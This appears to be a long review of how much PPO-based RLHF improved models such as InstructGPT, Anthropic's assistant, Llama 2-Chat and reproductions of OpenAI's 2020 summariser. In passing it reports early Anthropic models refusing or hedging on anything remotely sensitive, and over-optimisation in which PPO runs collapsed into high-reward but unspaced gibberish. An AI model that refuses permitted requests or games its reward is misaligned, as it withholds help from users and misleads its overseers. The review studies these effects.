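Coverage is also the quality that benefits most from extra words. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the PPO models learned to write summaries close to the maximum length. The researchers had tried to limit the effect of length by keeping only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, but a model could still benefit from writing summaries near the top of that range.

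Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length using the logarithm of the ratio between the two summaries' lengths. This lowered the larger PPO model's win rate against the references from about 70 to about 65 per cent, and its Elo lead over them from 147 points to 108. Length accounted for roughly a quarter of that lead and about a third of the PPO model's advantage over the supervised model.

Most of the preference for PPO therefore remains after the correction. But the correction applies only to labellers' overall choices, not to the separate ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in coverage came from longer summaries.

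### Transfer to news articles

The researchers then had the Reddit-trained models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The pretraining data included news, but the human comparisons and PPO training did not. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
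| 6.7B, pretraining only | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, SFT then PPO on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model, after SFT on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the model with supervised training on Reddit summaries scored slightly below one with no such training. The PPO model scored well above both and came close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned something about summaries in general, not just the habits of Reddit users.

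OpenAI goes further and says that, after controlling for length, the PPO model's summaries were rated higher than the human references. That estimate is less certain because the PPO summaries were on average only a little more than half as long as the references, and the two sets of lengths barely overlapped. The adjustment therefore depends on the assumption that the model's summaries would keep improving at lengths it rarely wrote.

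Lead-3 ranked first, as it had in 2019, but this time the labellers were well trained and had no reason to rush. Its summaries were about 50 per cent longer than the references. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, its score fell to 5.68, still slightly higher than the references' 5.54. They then looked at 143 of the labellers' judgements and found 20 in which lead-3 had beaten the reference by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, often because the website's editors had written the highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers' judgements were reasonable. Hasty raters therefore don't fully explain the 2019 result on news, because careful ones also preferred an article's opening sentences to the reference summaries.

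## Developers' studies of general assistants since 2022

Developers of a summariser can teach raters what a good output looks like because the model performs only one task. A general assistant may have to write a story, answer a question about a document or edit an email, often from a one-line request. With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied its 2020 method to this whole range of tasks. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings, and all the prompts for PPO came from customers. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

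### How much of InstructGPT's gain came from PPO

InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and GPT-3 with worked examples 71 per cent of the time. Both win rates include the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as PPO. The study's closest test of PPO alone compared InstructGPT with the largest SFT model, which InstructGPT beat 73.4 per cent of the time, plus or minus 2 points.

Splitting InstructGPT's total gain over GPT-3 by subtraction probably understates the effect of supervised fine-tuning. On the Elo scale, InstructGPT leads GPT-3 by about 301 points and the supervised model by 176, which would leave 125 points for the supervised stage. But InstructGPT leads GPT-3 with worked examples by only 156 points, so the same subtraction would place the supervised model 20 points below GPT-3 with worked examples, even though labellers rated the supervised model higher.

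The 73.4 per cent figure compares the PPO model with a different supervised model from the one PPO started from. The supervised model in the comparison had gone through the demonstrations 16 times, and the researchers had picked the version that scored best on the reward model. PPO started from a model that had gone through the demonstrations twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. More passes improved human ratings, so PPO probably started from the weaker model, and its improvement over that starting point could be larger than 73.4 per cent suggests. The figure is more useful for judging whether rankings and PPO together beat the best supervised model OpenAI could make from its demonstrations.

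The PPO stage also used about 12 times as much computing as the supervised baseline, 60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.) Some of this went to training on the pretraining text in PPO-ptx, which doubled the training time. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, far more than either stage.

### Appropriateness, invention and truthfulness

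Labellers' overall preferences don't show what had improved. OpenAI's announcement of the models gives more specific results for each stage.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Outputs with invented content, closed tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
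| Toxicity score when asked to be respectful (0 to 1) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

The first row is the most direct evidence on contextual appropriateness. The share of suitable outputs rose by 9.1 points from GPT-3 to the PPO model, but the supervised model had already gained 6.9 of those points. PPO's apparent contribution to this label is therefore about 2 points, much less than one might expect from a 73.4 per cent win rate. However, four in five of GPT-3's outputs were already suitable, which limited the possible gain, and a yes-or-no label can't show whether one suitable answer is better than another.

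On two other labels related to appropriateness, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3. It followed explicit constraints more often and missed the task entirely less often. Ouyang and colleagues chart both results by training stage but don't give the rates, and in the text they compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3. They also found that the model did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and that it had trouble writing summaries with a set number of sentences.

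The PPO models did worse than the supervised ones on invented content, the reverse of the win-rate results. Invented content was measured on closed tasks, such as summarising a document, where the output should contain only information from the request. Ouyang and colleagues report that the rate fell from 41 per cent for GPT-3 to 21 per cent for InstructGPT, a slightly smaller improvement than in the announcement. But the supervised model invented content in only 7.8 per cent of its outputs. By this measure, all of the improvement over GPT-3 came from demonstrations.

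One possible reason is length. Half of the labellers' demonstrations were 18 tokens or shorter, and a model that learns to give very short answers has little room to invent anything. Another is that labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness when they ranked outputs for the reward model. The study tested neither explanation directly.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions meant to draw out common misconceptions, the supervised model did slightly worse than GPT-3 and InstructGPT did about twice as well, so this gain does seem to come from the PPO stage. Its size depends on the scoring method. Automatic scoring put the largest InstructGPT model at 69 per cent and GPT-3 at 25, but Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues that the automatic scores overstated the PPO models' gains. In the human evaluation, the smallest InstructGPT model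 was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 at the same size.

#### Toxicity and bias

The fall in toxicity was small, came almost entirely before PPO, and depended on the instruction. The models completed sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and an automatic classifier scored the results. With a request to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. With no such request, the largest models' average scores were practically the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. With a request for "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400, well above GPT-3's 0.285 and the supervised model's 0.256, because the PPO model followed instructions more closely.

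The bias tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model with no preference assigns both sentences the same probability, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Lower entropy means a stronger preference for one of them. On the gender test, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When the prompt asked for respectful language, GPT-3 scored 0.796 and InstructGPT 0.696. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the results. They suggest that models trained on instructions become more certain of their answers whether or not those answers are stereotypes, so the measure may partly reflect confidence.

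#### Too much hedging

Some of InstructGPT's answers were appropriate in tone but unhelpful. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately, listed the factors involved and offered several possible outcomes. In fact, the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspect that this hedging came from their own instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters. The reward model may have learned to score hedging highly, and PPO would then have produced more of it.

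### Benchmark losses and how far PPO-ptx repaired them

The losses on SQuAD and translation were part of a wider pattern. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt, scored from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC: a conversation about a passage | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
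| DROP: questions that need some arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| RTE: whether a conclusion follows | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST: whether a review is positive | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

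PPO without the pretraining text did worse than GPT-3 on six of the eight tests. The losses were largest in extracting answers from a passage and translating sentences. The WSC result is less certain because that test has only 104 questions, and the drop from the supervised model amounts to 13 of them. Performance on RTE improved at every stage.

Adding pretraining text to PPO training (PPO-ptx) recovered all of the lost performance on SQuAD, QuAC and HellaSwag and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. It was less effective when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, it raised the SQuAD score from 43.7 to 59.9, still below GPT-3's 64.3.

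Adding pretraining text also became less effective as training continued. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Developers who trained for longer could not assume that the same amount of pretraining text would be enough.

### The test with new labellers

OpenAI's second group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the 40 labellers whose rankings trained the reward model. InstructGPT therefore doesn't suit only the people whose rankings it learned from.

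How well it suits other people is less clear. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey about themselves, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three-quarters were under 35. More than 96 per cent of the training prompts were in English. The prompts came from customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees and their contacts. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person label each comparison, so they could seldom tell which requests people disagreed about. Nobody asked the customers who wrote the prompts which answer they would have wanted.

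### Anthropic's assistant

Bai and colleagues offer a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because Anthropic's training had no stage of human demonstrations. PPO started from a model trained, through a technique called context distillation, to respond as if a set of example conversations preceded every request. Crowdworkers then talked to the PPO model and this starting model side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. They clearly preferred the PPO models. The paper plots the gains in Elo points for seven model sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, but does not give the exact figures.

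The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and found that the two goals conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other. One would expect this if the most helpful reply to a request for help with a bank robbery is also the most harmful.

The conflict made many of the early models' answers less appropriate. These models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had no examples of thoughtful answers to difficult requests. Flat refusals were easy to learn and scored very well. Using a larger share of helpfulness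 prompts in PPO partly solved the problem.

#### Weekly retraining

Because the reward model was less accurate on high-scoring answers, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers from its latest PPO models, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy about once a week. This process lasted about five weeks and produced 22,000 of the helpfulness comparisons.

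Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the earlier data. The newer models also had about 20 per cent more data and better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained two 52-billion-parameter models in the same way, each on about 44,000 comparisons. One used only comparisons of the earliest models' outputs, and the other used an even mixture of comparisons of outputs from early, middle and late models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. Both models were trained with PPO, so the difference must have come from the comparisons. The age of the human data can evidently matter a good deal, and a gain credited to PPO may come from newer labels.

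Better outputs were also harder to judge. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74 per cent of pairs from the earliest models and 67 per cent of pairs from the weekly models.

#### Comparison with professional writers

Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations with an assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the model's final reply to the writer's 56 per cent of the time, or 51 per cent for a version trained only to be helpful. To avoid picking an unusually good reply by chance, the researchers generated 17 replies to each prompt and used the one the reward model ranked in the middle.

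They advise caution about the result, mainly because the writers' prompts were easy. One asked for corrections to a short paragraph about going shopping. Another asked about the origin of the word "gaol", and the model's reply contained subtle errors that most readers would need a reference book to catch. The crowdworkers were not expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work.

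#### Reward and distance from the starting model

For much of PPO training, the gain in reward was proportional to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so doubling the gain required four times the divergence.

Bai and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose training changes the probability of each answer y from π₀(y) to π₀(y) + δ(y). If the changes are small, then

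$$\text{gain in reward} = \sum_y \delta(y)\,r(y), \qquad \text{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \frac{\delta(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Doubling every δ doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. The pattern suggests that PPO mostly made modest changes to what the model already did. The researchers speculate that it could help distinguish whether RLHF is teaching new skills or making existing good behaviour more common. Training that follows the square-root line would be making existing good behaviour more common. This conjecture agrees with OpenAI's remark that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

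A rough comparison in the appendix supports the same reading. The weekly PPO models seemed to do about as well as, or better than, best-of-N sampling with 64 replies from the starting model, though the two sets of results come from different stages of the project and aren't strictly comparable.

However, crowdworkers' choices showed smaller Elo gains than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the gap arose because the researchers had measured reward on the last reply of existing conversations, while the crowdworkers judged whole conversations with the new models. In a separate experiment, the researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model for PPO and the other as a check. Their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for PPO gave higher scores than the other, an early sign of over-optimisation.

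#### Benchmarks improved in the larger models

Anthropic's benchmark results differ from OpenAI's. In Anthropic's two largest models, RLHF raised scores on every test but one when the prompt had no worked examples, and left scores about the same when the prompt included them. Scores fell only in small models. Anthropic got these results without adding pretraining text to PPO training.

The two developers used mostly different tests, so their results conflict less than they seem to. On HellaSwag, the main test both used, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost 2.8 points in supervised fine-tuning and only 1 more with PPO when the prompt had no examples. Anthropic had no comparable supervised stage, which may be why its larger models did not show this loss.

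Anthropic applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using conversations that contained almost no code. This raised the larger models' scores on a coding test, but giving the coding model without RLHF a prompt with a few example conversations, some about code, improved its score slightly more. As with GPT-3 and its worked examples, a better prompt could provide some of the gains from RLHF.

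### Llama 2-Chat and GPT-4

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained Llama 2-Chat in five rounds of RLHF. In the first four, Meta used only rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning the model on answers chosen by best-of-N sampling. In the last round, it applied PPO on top of rejection sampling.

The main human evaluation compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2-Chat won 36 per cent of comparisons and tied 31.5 per cent. ChatGPT had also been through RLHF, so this result is little help in judging how much either model gained from it. Meta did compare the last version with and without the PPO step, but it used GPT-4 and its own reward models to evaluate the outputs. The reward models are unreliable measures here because PPO had trained the policy to raise their scores.

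OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) examines whether RLHF changed what the model knew. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, the base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the model after RLHF 74.0 per cent. OpenAI concludes that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. After RLHF, however, the model's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether it was right. The average shows no sign of the heavy losses seen in InstructGPT's first PPO models. Multiple-choice exams don't test coherence or appropriateness, so the comparison can't show whether RLHF improved either. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison on the written questions, where following instructions would have given the RLHF model an advantage unrelated to knowledge.

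### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Developers still commonly use supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of both methods, says this order typically gives the best reported results where a reliable reward model is available. Preference training is no longer central for reasoning and agents, whose work a program can often check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training for these tasks, says developers often skip preference training and go straight from an instruction-trained model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because preference training shapes taste well but correctness poorly. The 2022 results only partly fit that description, since InstructGPT's PPO stage coincided with more invented content but also with more truthful answers to TruthfulQA.

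With more stages, it is harder to tell what each one did. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence can't separate a stage's effect from what the model inherited from earlier ones, so it trains each model along five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, followed by DPO, followed by GRPO, and followed by both in either order. It balances the training data before the final stage so that most models start that stage with no strong leaning towards either of two groups' values. The study uses DPO for its preference stage and measures whose values a model adopts, so it doesn't measure PPO's effect on output quality. Unlike the InstructGPT comparison, however, it starts every later stage from a known model that the researchers also test by itself.

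In the 2026 experiment by He and colleagues, the ordinary PPO model beat its own starting model in 81 per cent of comparisons. A language model judged them, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 73.4 per cent that OpenAI's human labellers gave InstructGPT.

The table lists these comparisons. In the last column, "PPO's share" means the effect of the whole PPO stage, including the human comparisons used to train its reward model.

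| Model | Comparison | Rater | Reported result | Can PPO's share be read off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B | GPT-3 | OpenAI's labellers | Preferred 85% of the time | No, includes SFT |
| InstructGPT 175B | GPT-3 with worked examples | OpenAI's labellers | Preferred 71% of the time | No, includes SFT |
| InstructGPT 175B | SFT model of the same size | OpenAI's labellers | Preferred 73.4% of the time | Roughly; PPO started from a different SFT model |
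| InstructGPT, all sizes | SFT models, suitability for a customer assistant | OpenAI's labellers | 88.0% to 90.2% | Roughly, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's assistant, 52B | Its own starting model | Crowdworkers | Higher Elo score, shown only in a chart | Yes, from the chart |
| Anthropic's assistant, 52B | Professional writers | Crowdworkers | Preferred 56% of the time | No |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | ChatGPT | Human raters | 36% wins, 31.5% ties | No |
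| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Last version without PPO | Reward models and GPT-4 | Shown only in a chart | Yes, but only as model judges saw it |
| GPT-4 | Its base model | Exam answer keys | 73.7% to 74.0% | No, covers all later training |
| He and colleagues' PPO baseline, 2026 | Its own starting model | Model judge | Preferred 81% of the time | Yes, as a model judge saw it |

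## Independent reproductions and the public record

To check how PPO changed a model, outside researchers need the versions from just before and just after that stage. They can then generate answers to new prompts with both versions and ask their own raters which they prefer. Testing only the finished model can't establish which training stage made its answers good. To repeat the training, the researchers also need the prompts and human comparisons, or enough money to collect new ones.

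The instructions to raters matter because they define what "better" meant. InstructGPT's win rates, for example, don't show that its labellers had different priorities in training and in the final evaluation. The individual outputs and their scores are also useful, because anyone can use them to recalculate a result, for example to correct for length or account for repeated comparisons of the same prompt.

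Of OpenAI's early studies, the 2020 summarisation project comes closest to meeting these conditions. OpenAI released the project's code, the labellers' comparisons and individual ratings, and a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters.

### A reproduction of the 2020 summariser

Huang and colleagues rebuilt that project from scratch in 2024. They used Pythia, a family of open base models from the research group EleutherAI, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each type of model at each size with four random seeds, which control chance elements such as the order of the examples. They published all 36 resulting models (12 supervised, 12 reward and 12 PPO) with a training log for each, including the runs that failed.

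OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the trained models' summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. Larger PPO models won more often, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80 per cent of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models both did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released.

This supports two findings from 2020: that PPO can produce summaries a judge prefers to the human references, and that larger models gain more. It doesn't confirm the size of the original effect. OpenAI's human labellers preferred its 6.7-billion-parameter model about 70 per cent of the time, but GPT-3.5's choices can't be treated as equivalent to theirs. The figure of nearly 80 per cent also comes from the best of four runs, which would on average score about one standard deviation above their mean if the scores follow a bell curve. The models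 that beat OpenAI's were also two to five times its size.

The earlier stages of training also gave the expected results. Larger supervised models wrote summaries that shared more words and phrases with the reference summaries, and larger reward models predicted labellers' choices more accurately.

| Size of reward model | Matched labellers, Reddit posts | Matched labellers, news articles | Matched GPT-3.5 |
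|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | About 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

The reward models predicted people's preferences between news summaries about as well as between Reddit summaries, even though they had never trained on comparisons of news summaries. This agrees with the 2020 finding that what OpenAI's models learned from Reddit carried over to news.

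#### Two runs that collapsed

Both runs that ended in words without spaces were among the four PPO runs with the smallest model. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". These runs had high reward, but GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the references less than 20 per cent of the time.

A team that trained only one model of this size could easily have concluded that PPO works better or worse than it does. Most of the developers' human evaluations compared single training runs, because repeating a run and hiring raters for each version is expensive. Huang and colleagues report no collapse in their eight runs with the larger models, but eight runs are too few to rule it out. Even if nearly a third of such runs collapsed, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no collapse in eight runs.

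The single learning rate may have contributed to the collapses. Huang and colleagues chose it so that others could repeat their work without searching for a learning rate. A lower rate might have prevented the two small models from collapsing, but the experiment didn't test this.

#### What the public data revealed

Huang and colleagues worked independently of OpenAI, with different code and base models, but trained their reward models on OpenAI's human comparisons instead of collecting their own. If the 2020 labellers shared a mistaken preference, the new reward models could have learned it as well.

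Public data can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's comparisons come in numbered batches with little documentation, and the smallest reward model's accuracy ranged from 51 per cent on one batch to 77 per cent on another. The validation set covers 241 pairs of sources, such as a supervised model and a human reference, but the training set covers only 47. Low accuracy on validation data may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar kinds of summary.

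Labellers gave a confidence score from 1 to 9 with each choice between two summaries, and Huang and colleagues treated 1 as very low confidence. They were surprised that their largest reward model predicted choices scored 1 correctly 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for choices scored 9. Accuracy was lowest in the middle, at 58 to 59 per cent for scores of 4 and 6, and their table has no row for 5. A more natural reading, which anyone can check against the public data, is that 1 meant a strong preference for one summary and 9 a strong preference for the other.

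#### What the base model already knew

The researchers also estimated how much of each summary the base model would have written without further training. They checked each token in the trained models' summaries and found that the base model, given the same preceding text, would have ranked most of them first. The supervised and PPO models differed from it mainly at the start of a summary and at the end, where they produced the end marker and the base model would have continued the text.

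Huang and colleagues conclude that the ability to summarise arguably comes mostly from pretraining, much as OpenAI suggested for InstructGPT's abilities. But counting tokens probably understates the effect of the later training. The first few words of a summary can determine what the rest is about, and once a model with the later training has chosen them, a model without it may predict the same continuation.

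### What the model judge leaves open

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 rather than people to judge the summaries, so the reproduction can't show whether people would have preferred the new ones. They randomised the order of the two summaries and asked GPT-3.5 which better covered the important points without irrelevant detail, telling it to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence together. Because GPT-3.5 gave a single choice, the results can't show which of these qualities improved, or test the 2020 finding that coverage improved more clearly than coherence.

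The judge and the reward model also seem to have had similar preferences. The largest reward model matched GPT-3.5's choices 76.7 per cent of the time, but those of the labellers it was meant to imitate only 68.9 per cent of the time. The two figures may come from different sets of pairs, some easier than others. If the difference is real, PPO trained the policy against a reward model closer to GPT-3.5 than to the labellers, and GPT-3.5's ratings would overstate how much people liked the result.

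The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 per cent of the time, which is below chance, although it predicted the labellers' choices 62.8 per cent of the time. A policy trained with that reward model could therefore do badly when GPT-3.5 judged it, even if training went smoothly.

Length accounts for some of GPT-3.5's preference for the PPO summaries, but apparently not all of it. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and their win rate rose with length. But when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length relative to the reference, GPT-3.5 still favoured the PPO models at every length. The experiment can't show whether the win rate rose because GPT-3.5 is biased towards longer summaries or because longer summaries convey more of the post.

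One of the published samples contains an error that would not be visible in a win rate. In the original post, the writer's mother wakes the writer by turning up the television, and the writer retaliates by playing "Gangnam Style" so loudly that the bass shakes the walls. In the smallest PPO model's summary, the mother's noise shakes the walls. The 2020 rubric marked summaries down for even trivial invented details, and this mistake reverses who did what.

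The largest reward model scored the faulty summary 1.331 and the writer's own, accurate summary 1.336. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the two summaries almost equal chances of being preferred. A single example can't show how common such errors are, but the models are public, so another team could generate thousands of summaries and have people check them against the posts.

### General assistants and open recipes

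Huang and colleagues chose summarization for their reproduction partly because summaries are easier to judge than outputs such as 800 lines of generated code. Summaries are short, and a bad one usually misses something, gets a fact wrong or makes something up.

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues published AlpacaFarm, a framework for general instruction following in which language models simulate the people who give feedback. Researchers can use it to compare training methods without hiring raters for each one. As with using GPT-3.5 as a judge, the risk is that a method could do well by satisfying the simulated raters' habits, so people still need to confirm the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm and the 2020 study for the tendency of RLHF models to write longer outputs.

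The most open projects since then are of limited use for studying PPO. Lambert and Timbers (2026) say in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that open recipes in 2024, such as those for Llama 3 and Tülu 3, settled on supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Closed recipes in the same period used many stages of RLHF. An outsider who compares an open model before and after its preference stage is therefore probably measuring the effect of DPO.

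The Allen Institute for AI followed Tülu 3 with two fully open models, Olmo 3 in November 2025 and Olmo Hybrid in March 2026. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) lists them among his projects and describes the whole series as a move from replicating RLHF to the foundations of reasoning. This is a sensible research direction, but it means that even the most complete recent releases do little to test the 2020 and 2022 claims about PPO.

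Newer training methods also make it harder to find the right "before" model. According to Lambert, developers now add worked reasoning to the training text before supervised fine-tuning begins, and it is unclear whether a true base model with almost no such training still exists, even inside the laboratories. In 2026 some developers began to train several specialist models and have a final model learn from all of them. Lambert names DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra as examples and says the latest GPT models use the technique too. Any reinforcement learning in the specialists then affects the final model only indirectly. No version of the final model exists from just before that training, so even full access to the developer's files wouldn't provide a simple before-and-after comparison.

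### The text-davinci models

For much of 2022, outsiders cited a popular OpenAI model as an example of what RLHF does, although OpenAI hadn't trained it that way. In January, OpenAI announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, and described a training method that used demonstrations, comparisons, a reward model and PPO. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the models customers were using had a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a future publication.

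Many readers missed the footnote or took the difference to be minor. For this reason, a widely discussed essay about text-davinci-002 was originally called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse is a model's tendency to concentrate on a few outputs where many would be reasonable. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this on the forum LessWrong, after several sources told the essayist that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model. The essayist had by then discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had objected to RLHF as the explanation.

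OpenAI cleared up most of the confusion in a model index for researchers later that year. According to the index, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, training them on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It called this method FeedME. For text-davinci-003, it used PPO with a reward model trained on comparisons. OpenAI has since taken the index down, and it is now available only in web archives.

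In FeedME, people decide which outputs are good enough to imitate, much as the reward model selected outputs in Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 2-Chat. The model learns only from the chosen examples, so it isn't penalised for its own bad answers. Its training data also don't change as it improves.

The correction doesn't prove that supervised fine-tuning created the odd behaviour, either. A commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, which models had produced the top-rated outputs. Leike answered that they came from various earlier trained models, and that few if any were likely to have come from base models. OpenAI didn't specify how it had trained those earlier models, but if some had been through PPO, text-davinci-002 could have acquired the behaviour by training on their outputs.

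People still disagree about how much OpenAI was to blame. In a later discussion, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant calls the episode a clear case of lying. Another replies that OpenAI never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the InstructGPT paper, but that its documentation made this easy to believe and the company did little to correct the impression. The footnote supports the second view. It was accurate, but it mentioned a difference without describing it, and someone studying the model's behaviour needed that description.

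#### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

Once the index was public, the two models looked like a natural experiment, since one used supervised fine-tuning and the other used PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports a comparison made soon after text-davinci-003 came out in November 2022. Scale had an interest in the result because it had supplied human feedback to OpenAI and was promoting its own tool for comparing models.

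Scale first had both models classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6 per cent of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2 per cent. The difference is 11 reviews and could be due to chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30 per cent more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as the older model had been with examples. The newer model apparently relied less on examples to interpret the request.

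Scale's raters also compared the models' explanations of their classifications in a sample of 100 outputs. They preferred text-davinci-003's explanations about 75 per cent of the time, even though only text-davinci-002 had an example to follow. Scale also found that text-davinci-003 could write rhyming poems and make a fair attempt at iambic pentameter, while text-davinci-002 mostly failed to rhyme and ignored the metre.

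The newer model, text-davinci-003, was also much wordier than text-davinci-002. Its summaries of 60 introductions to Wikipedia articles were about 65 per cent longer, and when Scale asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words to the older model's 23. Scale thought the extra text usually contained something important, but advised customers who wanted brevity to use the older model. Raters often favour longer answers, so length may also have influenced their choice of explanations, and Scale didn't correct for it.

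It is tempting to credit PPO with all these differences, but the comparison can't support that:

- OpenAI warned in its index that models with the same training method might have different training data, so two models with different methods could differ in their data as well.
- OpenAI didn't say which model PPO started from. It may have had supervised training on demonstrations alone, or FeedME as well.
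- If the highly rated outputs came partly from PPO models, text-davinci-002 had already absorbed some of PPO's effects.
- The reward model for text-davinci-003 learned from comparisons, including which answers people rejected, while FeedME used only the best outputs.

The first three could make PPO's effect look larger or smaller than it is. The fourth would remain even if OpenAI had kept everything else the same, because it changes the human data along with the algorithm. Another commenter under the LessWrong correction suggested comparing the original GPT-3 and the two later models on many tasks. Someone replied that nobody outside OpenAI could tell what data the models had been trained on, so a proper test would have to train new models on known data.

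OpenAI told customers in an email, which Scale quotes, that its PPO model text-davinci-003 "produces higher quality writing" and would help them deliver clearer content. This is a direct claim about coherence. Scale's tests covered classification, poetry and the length of summaries, but didn't measure clarity.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

The InstructGPT paper gave the numbers of demonstrations, rankings and prompts, along with the labellers' instructions and the PPO settings. Developers now publish much longer documents about each new model, but these mostly cover risks and test results and include far less of this information about training.

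OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a short section on data and training, which states that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The section doesn't mention human comparisons, a reward model or a particular algorithm. In the card's opening summary, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't say there who or what did the grading.

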